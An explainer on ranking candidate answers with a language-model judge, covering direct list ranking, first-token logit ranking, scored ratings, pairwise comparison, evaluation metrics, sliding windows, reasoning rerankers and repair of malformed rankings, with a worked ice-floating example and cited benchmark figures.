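# Ranking Candidate Answers with a Language-Model Judge: Direct Ranking, First-Token Logits and Scored Ratings

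## How a language model is used to rank answers

To rank answers with a language-model judge, a program sends a large language model (the judge) a question, several answers to it (the candidates) and an instruction that names the criteria. The program then turns the model's output into an order from best to worst. In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the operation as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which may be a set of scores, a ranking, or a selection of one or more winners.

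A system may generate five answers to one question, rank them, and show the user only the best. Developers also compare chatbots by giving them the same questions and counting how often each one's answers win. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared six models this way on 80 two-turn questions. Many training methods need sets of answers with the better ones marked, and a language-model judge can mark them far more cheaply than people can. The Nectar dataset, for example, contains seven answers per prompt and GPT-4's judgments of them.

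Search systems also use language models for ranking. A fast first stage, often plain keyword matching, fetches perhaps a hundred passages, and a language model reorders them by relevance to the query. Search engineers call this second stage reranking, and much of the evidence on ranking methods comes from it. Relevance to a query differs from the quality of an answer, so this evidence may not fully apply to ranking answers.

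Take the question "Why does ice float on water?" and five candidates:

- A: "Ice is less dense than liquid water."
- B: "Air bubbles get trapped in the ice as it freezes, and they hold it up."
- C: "Water expands by about nine percent when it freezes, because its molecules lock into an open lattice. That makes ice less dense than the water around it, so it floats."
- D: "Ice is colder than the water, and cold things rise."
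- E: the same explanation as C, followed by two paragraphs about icebergs and shipping.

Suppose human readers agree on the order C > E > A > B > D for five candidate answers. Each letter identifies a candidate in the prompt and in the judge's reply. All scores and logits for these candidates are invented for illustration.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step it computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

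pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, whose neutral value is 1. Suppose the judge's next token will name the best candidate, and the logits of the five letters are C 5, A 4, E 3, D 1 and B 0. Softmax over these five tokens alone at T = 1 gives C a probability of 0.65, A 0.24, E 0.09, D 0.01 and B less than 0.01. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution and a higher one flattens it. C's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.46 at T = 2. The order of the five stays the same at any temperature, so sorting by logits gives the same ranking as sorting by probabilities.

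The program still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here C. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 about one run in three would start with a letter other than C. The program appends the chosen token to the text and the model computes new logits for the next position, so the second name in a written ranking depends on the first.

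Some providers return the logarithms of the token probabilities, or logprobs, along with the text. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports a case in which ChatGPT scored a piece of research. At the position of the score, the logprobs were −0.0032 for "3", −5.753 for "2" and −9.878 for "4". Raising e to each of these gives 99.7%, 0.3% and 0.005%. These percentages are the judgment distribution, meaning the probabilities of the possible verdicts at the point where the judge states one. The interface limited the output to five alternatives per position. The score was the fourth token of the reply, so a program has to find the right position before reading the probabilities.

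### Three methods, and comparison in pairs

In direct ranking, the judge receives all the candidates in one prompt and writes out their order, for instance "C > A > E > D > B". A program then reads the identifiers from the text. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) applied the method to search passages under the name "permutation generation". The method appealed at the time partly because it needs only the judge's text output, whereas earlier prompting methods relied on log probabilities, which were unavailable for GPT-4.

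First-token ranking can use the same prompt but stops at the first position of the judge's answer, where the top candidate's identifier would appear. The program reads the logits of all five identifiers at that position and sorts by them. With the logits above, the result is again C > A > E > D > B, using only one output token. In *FIRST*, Reddy, Doo and colleagues (2024) developed this method for search. The method assumes that the logits at the first position also put the losing candidates in a sensible order. A model that writes rankings uses that position to predict the winner, so this assumption has to be tested.

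In scored rating, the judge gives each candidate a number separately, and the program sorts the candidates by those numbers. A typical template, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has the judge reason step by step and then give a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The five candidates might score C 9, E 7, A 7, B 3 and D 2, which leaves E and A tied. If the judgment distribution is available, the program can sort by the most probable score (the mode score) or by the average of all scores weighted by their probabilities (the mean score).

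The common alternative to all of these methods is pairwise comparison, in which the judge receives two candidates and picks the better one or declares a tie. Five candidates make ten pairs. A program can then rank the candidates by points, giving each one point per win and half a point per tie. Judges often favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt (position bias), so careful users run every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls.

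| Method | Calls for n candidates | Calls for five | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 1, if all fit in the prompt | 1 | The written list |
| First-token ranking | 1, if all fit in the prompt | 1 | Identifier logits at the first position |
| Scored rating | n | 5 | One score per candidate |
| Pairwise comparison, both orders | n(n − 1) | 20 | One verdict per call |

Comparing every pair of 100 search passages takes 4,950 comparisons, so people look for ways to skip some. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes using the judge as the comparison step in heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm, so that the number of comparisons grows as n log n instead of n². *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) still puts the number of comparisons at n², because a judge's preferences can be circular. For example, it may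 prefer C to A, A to E, and E to C. A sorting algorithm that skips pairs will still return an order in that case, but the order depends on which pairs it compared.

Researchers usually classify these methods by how many candidates go into each prompt. Scored rating is "pointwise", comparison in pairs is "pairwise", and direct and first-token ranking are both "listwise". Search also uses a fourth kind, "setwise", in which the model picks the relevant passages from a small group. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) describes it as a way to pack several pairwise comparisons into one prompt.

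The methods also differ in how much the judge can compare. A judge that sees all five candidates can weigh E's padding directly against A's brevity. A judge that scores E and A in separate calls must apply the same standard each time. Zheng and colleagues point out that separate grades can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. But showing the judge several answers together also exposes it to influences unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) rate sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise and high for listwise. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work, add that pairwise judges are influenced more by superficial traits such as length and tone, while pointwise judges are more easily deceived by answers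 designed to fool them.

### Measuring how good a ranking is

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite order. The human order of the ice answers is C > E > A > B > D and the judge's is C > A > E > D > B. The two orders differ for the pairs A, E and B, D, so the distance is 2. Dividing by the total of 10 pairs gives a normalised distance of 0.2. The Kendall tau correlation is 1 minus twice the normalised distance, which here is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and averages 0 for unrelated rankings.

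Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same candidate as people do. In the example that is 8 of 10, or 0.8. When the judge covers every pair and there are no ties, it equals 1 minus the normalized Kendall distance, but benchmarks mostly apply it to one pair per item. Wang and colleagues used pairs from MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, and the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred answer to each. A correct winner earned 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a wrong winner 0, so guessing scores 50%. From MT-Bench they kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. This gives clean labels but probably removes many close calls, so accuracy should be higher than on the full set.

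Search researchers mostly use nDCG@10, which gives more weight to the top of the list. Each item has a relevance grade, and an item's contribution shrinks with its position:

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 10

nDCG@10 is a ranking's DCG@10 divided by that of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If C has a grade of 3, E 2, A 1, and B and D 0, the judge's order has a DCG@10 of 3 + 1/1.585 + 2/2 = 4.63. The ideal order has 3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76, so the judge's nDCG@10 is 0.97. Swapping B and D doesn't affect the score because both have a grade of 0. If the judge's only mistake had been to put E above C, the score would have been 0.92, lower than with its two actual mistakes, even though the Kendall distance would have been only 1. Papers often multiply nDCG@10 by 100, and some use 2^rel − 1 in place of the plain grade.

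### Two lines of work

Ranking with language models began in search. Abdallah and colleagues trace it from monoBERT in 2019 to monoT5 in 2020. Its developers trained monoT5 to answer "true" or "false" when given a query and a passage, and used the probability of "true" as the passage's score, which is in effect a scored rating. In 2023 several groups prompted general models instead of training special ones. One group asked GPT-3 for reordered lists, another had a model compare passages in pairs, and *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* tested ChatGPT and GPT-4.

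On the 43 queries of TREC DL19, a 2019 web-search test, GPT-4 reached an nDCG@10 of 75.6, compared with 71.8 for the largest monoT5 and 50.6 for the keyword search that supplied the passages. Because GPT-4 might have been trained on the test questions, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* included a new test built from material that appeared after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 led there too, by 90.5 to 84.6, though the test had only 21 questions. In 2025, Abdallah and colleagues tested 22 methods using queries that were new as of that May and found that the advantage of large models on familiar queries carried over unevenly to new ones.

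First-token ranking followed in June 2024, and *An Early FIRST Reproduction and Improvements to Single-Token Decoding* (2024) re-examined it that November. More recent rerankers reason before they rank. *MemRerank* (2026) mentions models trained with reinforcement learning to produce the reasoning and the ranking together.

The other line of work began with the evaluation of generated text. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which works badly for open-ended questions with many good answers. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (May 2023), Chiang and Lee gave language models the same instructions, texts and questions as human raters. The models also gave higher ratings to the texts that experts rated higher.

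A month later, Zheng and colleagues gave the approach its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and tested it on a larger scale, with 58 expert-level raters and about 3,000 votes. When GPT-4 compared first-turn answers in pairs, it agreed with the human experts on 85% of votes, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in strength to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the lower figure is the better guide to what that judge could do with candidates of similar quality.

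Specialised judges came soon after. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, all from 2023. Li and colleagues describe later judges trained with reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning ending in a correct verdict.

Wang and colleagues combined the two lines of work by having GPT-4o rank whole lists of chatbot answers. They inferred its preferences from the ranking it wrote and also from the probabilities it assigned to the answers' identifiers, an approach borrowed from *FIRST* and an earlier setwise method. Their lists had six or seven answers each, whereas a search reranker typically starts with a hundred passages, many of them irrelevant. Filtering out irrelevant passages is probably easier than choosing between two decent answers to the same question.

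## Asking the judge for the whole ranking in text

A direct-ranking prompt for the ice answers could read like this:

> Rank the five answers below by how well they answer the question. Put accuracy first and clarity second, and do not reward length.
>
> Question: Why does ice float on water?
>
> [A] Ice is less dense than liquid water.
>
> (B to E follow in the same way.)
>
> List all five answers, each exactly once, from best to worst. Reply only with the letters, in the form [X] > [Y].

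The historical template for such prompts is RankGPT, the 2023 prompt from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*. It opened by describing the model as an assistant that ranks passages. The program then sent each passage in its own message, numbered in square brackets, and inserted a ready-made reply after it, such as "Received passage [1]". The last message repeated the query and asked the model to list the identifiers from most to least relevant, in the form "[] > []", without explanation. The open-source reranking toolkit in *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) still used RankGPT as the default prompt for OpenAI's models.

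RankGPT's only criterion is relevance to the query. Prompts for judging answers usually need more criteria. The prompt Wang and colleagues used for seven chatbot answers lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and ethicality. The judge must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The prompt doesn't weight these criteria, so two judges could both follow it and still disagree about answer E, which is accurate but padded.

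Letters work well as labels for short lists because each is normally a single token. Wang and colleagues also put a start and an end marker around each answer, which helps when answers contain their own headings or lists. *RankZephyr* (Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2023) changed every "[n]" inside a passage to "(n)" so that the model would not confuse a citation mark with a passage label.

RankGPT's chat prompt did not explicitly require a complete list. RankZephyr put everything into one message and added this requirement. Judges still sometimes omit or repeat candidates, and the program then has to repair the reply. A strict list also does not allow ties, so Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to break them at random.

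Wang and colleagues asked the judge for letters separated by commas inside double square brackets. Many programs now request JSON, a standard data format, such as {"ranking": ["C", "E", "A", "B", "D"]}. Some providers can enforce a schema by blocking any token that would break it. A schema can restrict each entry to the five letters and fix the length at five. Ruling out repeats is harder because the permitted letters change after every choice, and not every provider supports it, so a list that contains C twice may still satisfy the schema.

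RankGPT's prompt tells the model not to explain its ranking, which keeps replies short. If a prompt does allow reasoning, the reasoning should come before the ranking because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a rationale written after the verdict depends on the verdict already chosen. In JSON, this means putting the reasoning field first.

The exact wording of the prompt may matter less than this suggests. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini with three prompt templates on TREC DL19, the 2019 web-search test. RankGPT and its variant RankGPT-APEER both reached an nDCG@10 of about 73.4, and LRL, another 2023 prompt, reached 71.3. These were single runs, so the two-point gap could be partly noise.

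### How the judge writes the list

Because each identifier depends on those before it, the probability of a whole ranking y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for a prompt x is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If an identifier takes several tokens, as "[99]" does in many models, its factor is itself a product.

Greedy decoding can return a ranking that is less probable than another, because it picks the most probable answer for each place without looking ahead. Suppose the judge puts C first with probability 0.65, as in the earlier example, and then gives A 0.50 and E 0.45 for second place. Greedy decoding picks A. If the judge then gives E 0.90 for third place and D 0.60 for fourth, B comes last, and the ranking C > A > E > D > B has a probability of 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.18. Suppose that with E in second place, the judge would instead give A 0.95 for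 third and B 0.70 for fourth. The ranking C > E > A > B > D, which is also the human order, then has a higher probability of 0.65 × 0.45 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.19.

Once the judge has put A in second place, it can't delete it, so E can be third at best. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DiffuRank*, argue that such early errors also spread, because every later choice builds on them. They tried a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. In one version, the model computes the probability of every identifier at every place in a single step. A matching algorithm then finds the assignment of identifiers to places with the highest total probability.

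On eight datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests from different fields, this version averaged an nDCG@10 of 49.3 without fine-tuning. The same diffusion model scored 46.0 with ordinary list-writing, and Qwen3-8B, a conventional model of the same size, scored 50.9. After fine-tuning, the matching version reached 55.2 and the best conventional model 54.3. Early errors may well spread, but a one-point lead between different base models is weak evidence of how much harm they do.

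The product formula also affects training. Developers usually fine-tune a model to write rankings by raising the probability of each token in a reference list, which penalises an error at place 90 as heavily as one at place 1. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sliding Windows Are Not the End*, instead weighted each identifier by 1 + 1/log₂(p + 1), where p is its place. The first identifier gets a weight of 2 and the hundredth about 1.15. Without the weights, the model scored about 0.7 points lower on BEIR.

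The reference lists also need a sensible order from top to bottom. In *Rank-without-GPT*, Zhang, Hofstätter and colleagues (2023) trained models on standard search labels, which mark about one relevant passage per query and leave the rest in arbitrary order. These models performed worse than models trained on lists ordered by plain keyword search. When the lists were well ordered, training on 5,000 queries with 20 passages each gave 97% of the effectiveness of training on 10,000.

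### Seeing all the candidates together

A judge that sees all the answers can use one to check another. For example, answer C explains why water expands when it freezes, which makes it easier to notice what A leaves out. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* suggests similar reasons for its results, namely that the model can pick up small differences between passages and that the passages can fill in context for each other. On the BEIR tests in *DiffuRank*, Qwen3-8B did better when ranking a list than when scoring each passage separately (50.9 against 45.1), though fine-tuning erased the gap.

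Picking a good first item seems easier than ordering the rest. On TREC DL19, ChatGPT nearly matched GPT-4 on nDCG@1, which measures only the top item (82.2 against 82.6), but trailed it on nDCG@10 (65.8 against 75.6).

The task also gets harder quickly as the list grows. Five candidates have 120 possible orders, seven have 5,040, and twenty have more than 2 × 10¹⁸. The prompt gets longer too, and the judge has to keep track of which identifiers it has already used. Liu, Ma and colleagues measured the effect of list length by giving models 100 passages either all at once or in overlapping groups of 20. The table shows average nDCG@10 on eight BEIR datasets.

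| Model | Groups of 20 | All 100 at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 | 40.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2 | 40.1 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's rankings | 51.9 | 52.4 |

The keyword search that supplied the passages scored 43.8, so two of the small models ranked them worse than the search had. Fine-tuning reversed the result, and on TREC DL19 the fine-tuned model also took 29% less time per query when given all 100 passages at once. These models date from 2024, and newer ones handle long prompts better, so the penalty without fine-tuning is probably smaller now.

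### The sliding window

Five or seven answers fit easily into one prompt. For longer lists, search programs mostly use the sliding window from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, which works from the back of the list to the front. With 100 passages, a window of 20 and a step of 10, the first call ranks the passages in positions 81 to 100. The best ten move up to positions 81 to 90, and the second call ranks them with the passages in positions 71 to 80. This repeats until the last call ranks positions 1 to 20.

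For n items, a window of w and a step of s, the number of calls is 1 + (n − w)/s, rounded up. Here that is 1 + 80/10 = 9. Published counts differ slightly. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports ten requests, and the formula in *RankLLM* gives eight because it leaves out the first window.

If the judge makes no mistakes, one pass puts the ten best passages in the first ten places. At most nine better passages can share a window with any of them, so each is always ranked in the front half and carried into the next window. But if the eleventh best starts in the last 20 together with all ten better passages, the first call puts it in position 91, where it stays because no later window includes that position.

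Any passage can reach first place, but one that starts near the back must rank in the front half in every call to get there. The last column below assumes that each call ranks a deserving passage in the front half 95% of the time, independently of the other calls.

| Starting position | Calls needed to reach the top ten | Lowest possible final position | Chance of reaching the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
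| 1–10 | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 11–20 | 2 | 30 | 90% |
| 41–50 | 5 | 60 | 77% |
| 71–80 | 8 | 90 | 66% |
| 81–100 | 9 | 100 | 63% |

A passage can therefore climb 99 places in one pass but fall at most 19, so a useless passage that starts first still ends in the top 20. Both effects favour the order from the first search stage.

Getting a reliable order for the whole list takes more passes. Liu, Ma and colleagues set aside the top ten after each pass and ran the window again over the remaining 90, then 80, and so on. Ranking 100 passages this way takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 calls. They liken the method to bubble sort, which compares neighbouring items and settles one place per pass. Bubble sort is the same procedure with a window of two and a step of one.

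An option that takes less compute is to run the window over the same list again, but the gains are small for the extra calls. With ChatGPT on TREC DL19, three passes took three times as many calls as one and raised nDCG@10 from 65.8 to 67.0, but lowered nDCG@1 from 82.2 to 78.3. Pradeep and colleagues found that three passes raised their model's scores on five of six test sets, by less than a point each time, and lowered its score on the sixth.

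Having a stronger model, GPT-4, rerank only the top 30 passages from ChatGPT's ranking worked better, raising nDCG@10 to 73.6. A full GPT-4 pass scored two points higher but cost about five times as much as GPT-4's top-30 rerank.

Widening the window also reduces the number of calls. With a long-context version of ChatGPT, widening it from 20 passages to 80 lowered nDCG@10 only from 67.1 to 65.6. The calls have to run one after another, because each window includes the top-ranked passages from the previous one. In 2023, a full GPT-4 pass took about 32 seconds per query.

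### Writing out the pairs first

A judge can also compare the candidates two at a time and then write the full ranking, all in a single reply. The Nectar dataset was built using this format, and Wang and colleagues tested a version of it. Seven answers make 21 pairs, which the prompt lists in random order, for example (G, C), (B, G), (C, D). The judge first writes an array with one entry per pair, either the letter of the better answer or "=" for a tie. It then uses these verdicts to rank all seven answers.

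This made GPT-4o less accurate, although it looks like a sensible way to get a more thorough judgment. The table gives the share of pairs on which GPT-4o agreed with the reference labels. The labels for MT-Bench came from human preferences, and those for Nectar came from GPT-4o's own separate pairwise judgments. RM-Bench tests sensitivity to subtle errors in content.

| What the program reads | Nectar | RM-Bench | MT-Bench |
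|---|---|---|---|
| The pairwise verdicts | 80.4% | 62.1% | 80.8% |
| The list written after the verdicts | 82.2% | 62.4% | 83.7% |
| A list written directly | 86.1% | 69.9% | 86.8% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the verdicts act like a chain of reasoning, which tends to push a judge's probabilities toward 0 or 1 and so destroys information about close calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figures above come from the written text alone, not the probabilities. Another possibility is that the judge decides each comparison hastily, in one token and with the pair in only one order, and then tends to produce a ranking consistent with those verdicts.

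The verdicts' one advantage was that they showed the least position bias, while the direct list showed the most. But they take much more computation as lists grow. Twenty candidates would need 190 verdicts, one for each pair, before the judge could start the list.

### Reasoning models that write rankings

A reasoning model writes a longer analysis before its answer. It can draft an order, correct mistakes and revise the order before it outputs the first identifier. It still generates the final list one identifier at a time, but each choice now depends on the analysis as well as the prompt. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) suggests that models which go straight from passages to a ranking may do poorly on queries that need several steps of inference or fine comparisons.

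Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, trained a model to work this way with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training favours those that earn a high reward. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and only 179 queries with human relevance grades. For each query they drew 50 random sets of 20 passages, which gave about 12,000 training examples after filtering. The model had to write its reasoning in one marked block and the ranking in another. The main part of the reward was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

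r_rank = (nDCG of the new order − nDCG of the starting order) / (best possible nDCG − nDCG of the starting order)

The total reward was 0.8 × r_rank, plus 0.1 for having both blocks and 0.1 for a correctly formatted list. With the relevance grades from before, the ice answers have an nDCG@10 of 0.69 in the starting order A, B, C, D, E. The order C > A > E > D > B raises it to 0.97, out of a possible 1. That is 91% of the possible improvement, so the total reward is 0.93 when both 0.1 rewards are included.

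The next table gives nDCG@10 on two TREC web-search tests, seven BEIR datasets and BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the relevant passages requires reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | TREC | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Off | 65.5 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | On, by prompt only | 65.9 | 51.4 | 15.4 |
| REARANK-7B | Off | 68.2 | 52.9 | 16.4 |
| REARANK-7B | On | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |
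| Qwen3-32B | Off | 70.9 | 54.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 71.6 | 54.1 | 18.2 |

Asking an untrained model to reason helped only a little. Training helped much more, and part of the gain remained with reasoning switched off. The gap between REARANK's scores with and without reasoning may overstate what reasoning contributes, because the model was never trained to answer without it. Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model, gained almost nothing from its thinking mode. GPT-4, by then two years old, still scored higher than REARANK on TREC and BEIR, but it scored lower on BRIGHT, with 16.8.

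Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve the rankings either. When Zhang and colleagues had REARANK rank the same biology passages 50 times per query, they found no clear link between the length of the reasoning and the quality of the result. They also found that Qwen3-235B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B on TREC and BEIR, which they attributed to the larger model repeatedly reconsidering its own conclusions. Reasoning is also slow: ranking 20 passages with DeepSeek-R1 took them 90 to 120 seconds.

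Later systems differ mostly in what their training rewards. According to *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), Rank-R1 is rewarded only for naming the best document, while ReasonRank's reward accounts for the several rounds of a sliding window. An item that finishes eleventh in one window drops out of the next, so a reward for the final list fits the procedure better than one for a single window. It is less clear whether the reasoning carries over to new material. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning helps list-writing models on data like their training data, but makes their results more variable and less accurate elsewhere. REARANK's gains on BEIR suggest that reasoning can carry over, though they were smaller than its gains on TREC.

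The most recent design, *Re3Rank* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026), has a model write an analysis of the question and the candidates, but not a ranked list. It then uses a few selected attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens, to measure how strongly the tokens of that analysis draw on each candidate. This gives every candidate a continuous score without choosing identifiers from left to right. The 4-billion-parameter version beat the strongest of 11 other rerankers by 3.11 points of nDCG@10, averaged over nine benchmarks.

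## Reading the ranking from the reply, including missing and repeated items

The judge's list reaches the program as plain text, sometimes with an explanation around it. Suppose the judge sees the five ice answers and replies:

> Answers [A] and [C] both mention density. RANKING: [C] > [A] > [C] > [F] > [E]

A parser can turn this into a ranking in six steps:

1. Find the answer. Keep only the text after the last "RANKING:".
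2. Extract the identifiers. A pattern that matches one capital letter in square brackets gives C, A, C, F, E.
3. Drop identifiers that belong to no candidate. There is no F, which leaves C, A, C, E.
4. Keep the first of any repeats, which leaves C, A, E.
5. Compare the result with the full set. B and D are missing.
6. Apply a repair rule for the missing candidates, and log the raw reply along with what was wrong with it.

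Without the first step, the parser would pick up the A in the explanation and rank it above C. The brackets prevent a similar error. "A" is also an English word, so a parser that accepts bare letters would read the first word of "A better answer would mention the lattice" as a label. If the candidates are numbered, it could mistake dates and percentages for labels. A judge that reasons at length may also write several rankings before its final one, so the parser should take the last.

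Keeping the first of any repeats is only a convention. A second C in a best-to-worst list probably means that the judge failed to track which letters it had used. If the list has the right length, each repeat also means that another candidate is missing. In C > A > E > C > D, the second C may be a mistake for B, but the parser can't determine this from the reply.

The RankLLM toolkit of Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues began as a fork of the RankGPT code and follows nearly the same steps. It strips extra text such as justifications, keeps only the first occurrence of any repeated candidate, and appends missing candidates at the end in their original order. It also stores every prompt and reply, so a user can later run a different parser on the same text.

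### What to do about missing candidates

The repair rule matters more than the rest of the parser because it determines how the program treats candidates the judge left out. The table shows six rules applied to the reply "C, A, E" when there are five candidates. The last column counts how many of the ten possible pairs each rule puts in order.

| Repair rule | Result | Pairs put in order |
|---|---|---|
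| Append the missing ones in input order | C > A > E > B > D | 10 |
| Tie the missing ones | C > A > E, then B and D both at rank 4.5 | 9 |
| Keep the partial ranking | C > A > E | 3 |
| Ask again | Depends on the new reply | 10 if it is complete |
| Discard the run | None | 0 |
| Fall back to the input order | A > B > C > D > E | 10, without using the reply |

Appending the missing answers in prompt order puts B above D only because B came first in the prompt, since the judge's reply doesn't compare the two. If the program had shown D first, the same rule would have put D above B. In the full ranking from the earlier example, this judge put D above B, so the repair would reverse that order. Human readers happen to prefer B, so the repaired ranking looks more accurate than the judge's own.

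Repeating the run doesn't help if the input order stays fixed. If the judge leaves out B and D in 100 runs, B finishes above D in all 100, which looks like a strong preference. Shuffling the candidates before each run fixes this, because each of the two then comes first about half the time.

The tie rule avoids the problem by giving B and D the average of ranks 4 and 5. In general, if k of n candidates are missing, each gets rank n − (k − 1)/2. Like appending, this puts every missing candidate below every listed one. That is reasonable if the reply hit a length limit, since the judge would have listed the missing candidates last, or if the judge listed only the answers it judged good. But a judge that skips an item halfway through a list of twenty may have skipped a good one.

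Such a skip does more damage in a sliding window, because both rules put the skipped passage in the half of the window that is not carried forward, however relevant it is.

Keeping the partial ranking uses only what the judge wrote, but the next program must then accept lists of different lengths, which matters mostly when it pools several runs. Discarding the run also avoids inventing results for the missing pairs, but it loses the three comparisons the judge did make.

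Falling back to the input order also discards them and replaces them with an arbitrary ranking. For the ice answers, the order A to E disagrees with the human order on five of the ten pairs, the same as a random ranking would on average. The fallback is less harmful in search, because the input order is normally the ranking from the first search stage.

A program can use this fallback without anyone having chosen it. If the judge refuses to rank, the parser finds no identifiers, so the append rule adds all five candidates in input order. Unless the program logs the failure, the result looks like an ordinary ranking.

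### How often replies are malformed

Search researchers usually sort replies into four groups: valid, wrong format, repeated identifiers and missing identifiers. The first four rows of the table are from Pradeep and colleagues (2023), and the rest are from Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2025). All the figures are for passages from search, and all the models are old.

| Model | Valid | Wrong format | Repeated | Missing |
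|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, windows of 20 | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| RankZephyr trained on 20 passages, windows of 20 | 98.9% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| RankZephyr trained on 20 passages, windows of 10 | 38.7% | 1.0% | 12.1% | 48.2% |
| RankZephyr trained on varied lengths, windows of 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RankGPT prompt | 63.4% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RankGPT-APEER prompt | 22.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 75.7% |
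| GPT-4o-mini, LRL prompt | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 2.4% | 26.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Each reply counts in only one group, so some of Qwen's replies with repeats may have left candidates out as well.

The causes of invalid replies differ. Most of GPT-4's failures were refusals to rank. The RankZephyr model trained only on lists of 20 failed on lists of 10, though 99.9% of its replies for pairs were valid. Training on lists of varied length fixed this. Pradeep and colleagues also removed malformed lists from the training data, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that their model wouldn't learn the mistakes. For GPT-4o-mini, changing only the prompt lowered the share of valid replies from 63% to 23%.

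The usual quality scores barely reflect these failures. Averaged over five yearly TREC web-search tests, GPT-4o-mini's nDCG@10 was 61.1 with the RankGPT prompt and 60.5 with RankGPT-APEER, even though three-quarters of the RankGPT-APEER replies left something out. When reranking keyword-search results in windows of 10, the RankZephyr model with 39% valid replies scored less than a point below the version with 100%. With passages from two stronger search systems, the 39% version scored about a point higher on one of the two test sets.

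The most likely explanation is that most of the omitted passages belonged near the bottom, where they don't affect nDCG@10. The repair rule then put them in the search engine's order, which is better than a random one. Neither helps someone who is ranking five shuffled chatbot answers and cares about the whole list. For that use, a good nDCG@10 on a repaired list is weak evidence that the judge's replies are complete.

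### Asking again

Newer models still fail on long lists. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B compare a photograph of a person with numbered photographs of candidates and rank them by how likely they were to show the same person. The model had to end its reply with the word "RANKING:" and every number exactly once. If it didn't, the program asked again, up to twice.

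The table shows the range across four test scenarios and two ways of choosing the candidates. "Corrected" means that a second or third attempt produced a valid list, and "unrecovered" means that no attempt did.

| Candidates, at most | Corrected | Unrecovered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1–0.7% | 0.0–0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1–0.6% | 0.0–0.9% |
| 16 | 1.8–5.3% | 0.0–1.5% |
| 20 | 3.3–8.9% | 0.0–1.6% |
| 30 | 6.0–20.9% | 0.1–1.7% |
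| 40 | 4.7–32.0% | 0.1–2.6% |

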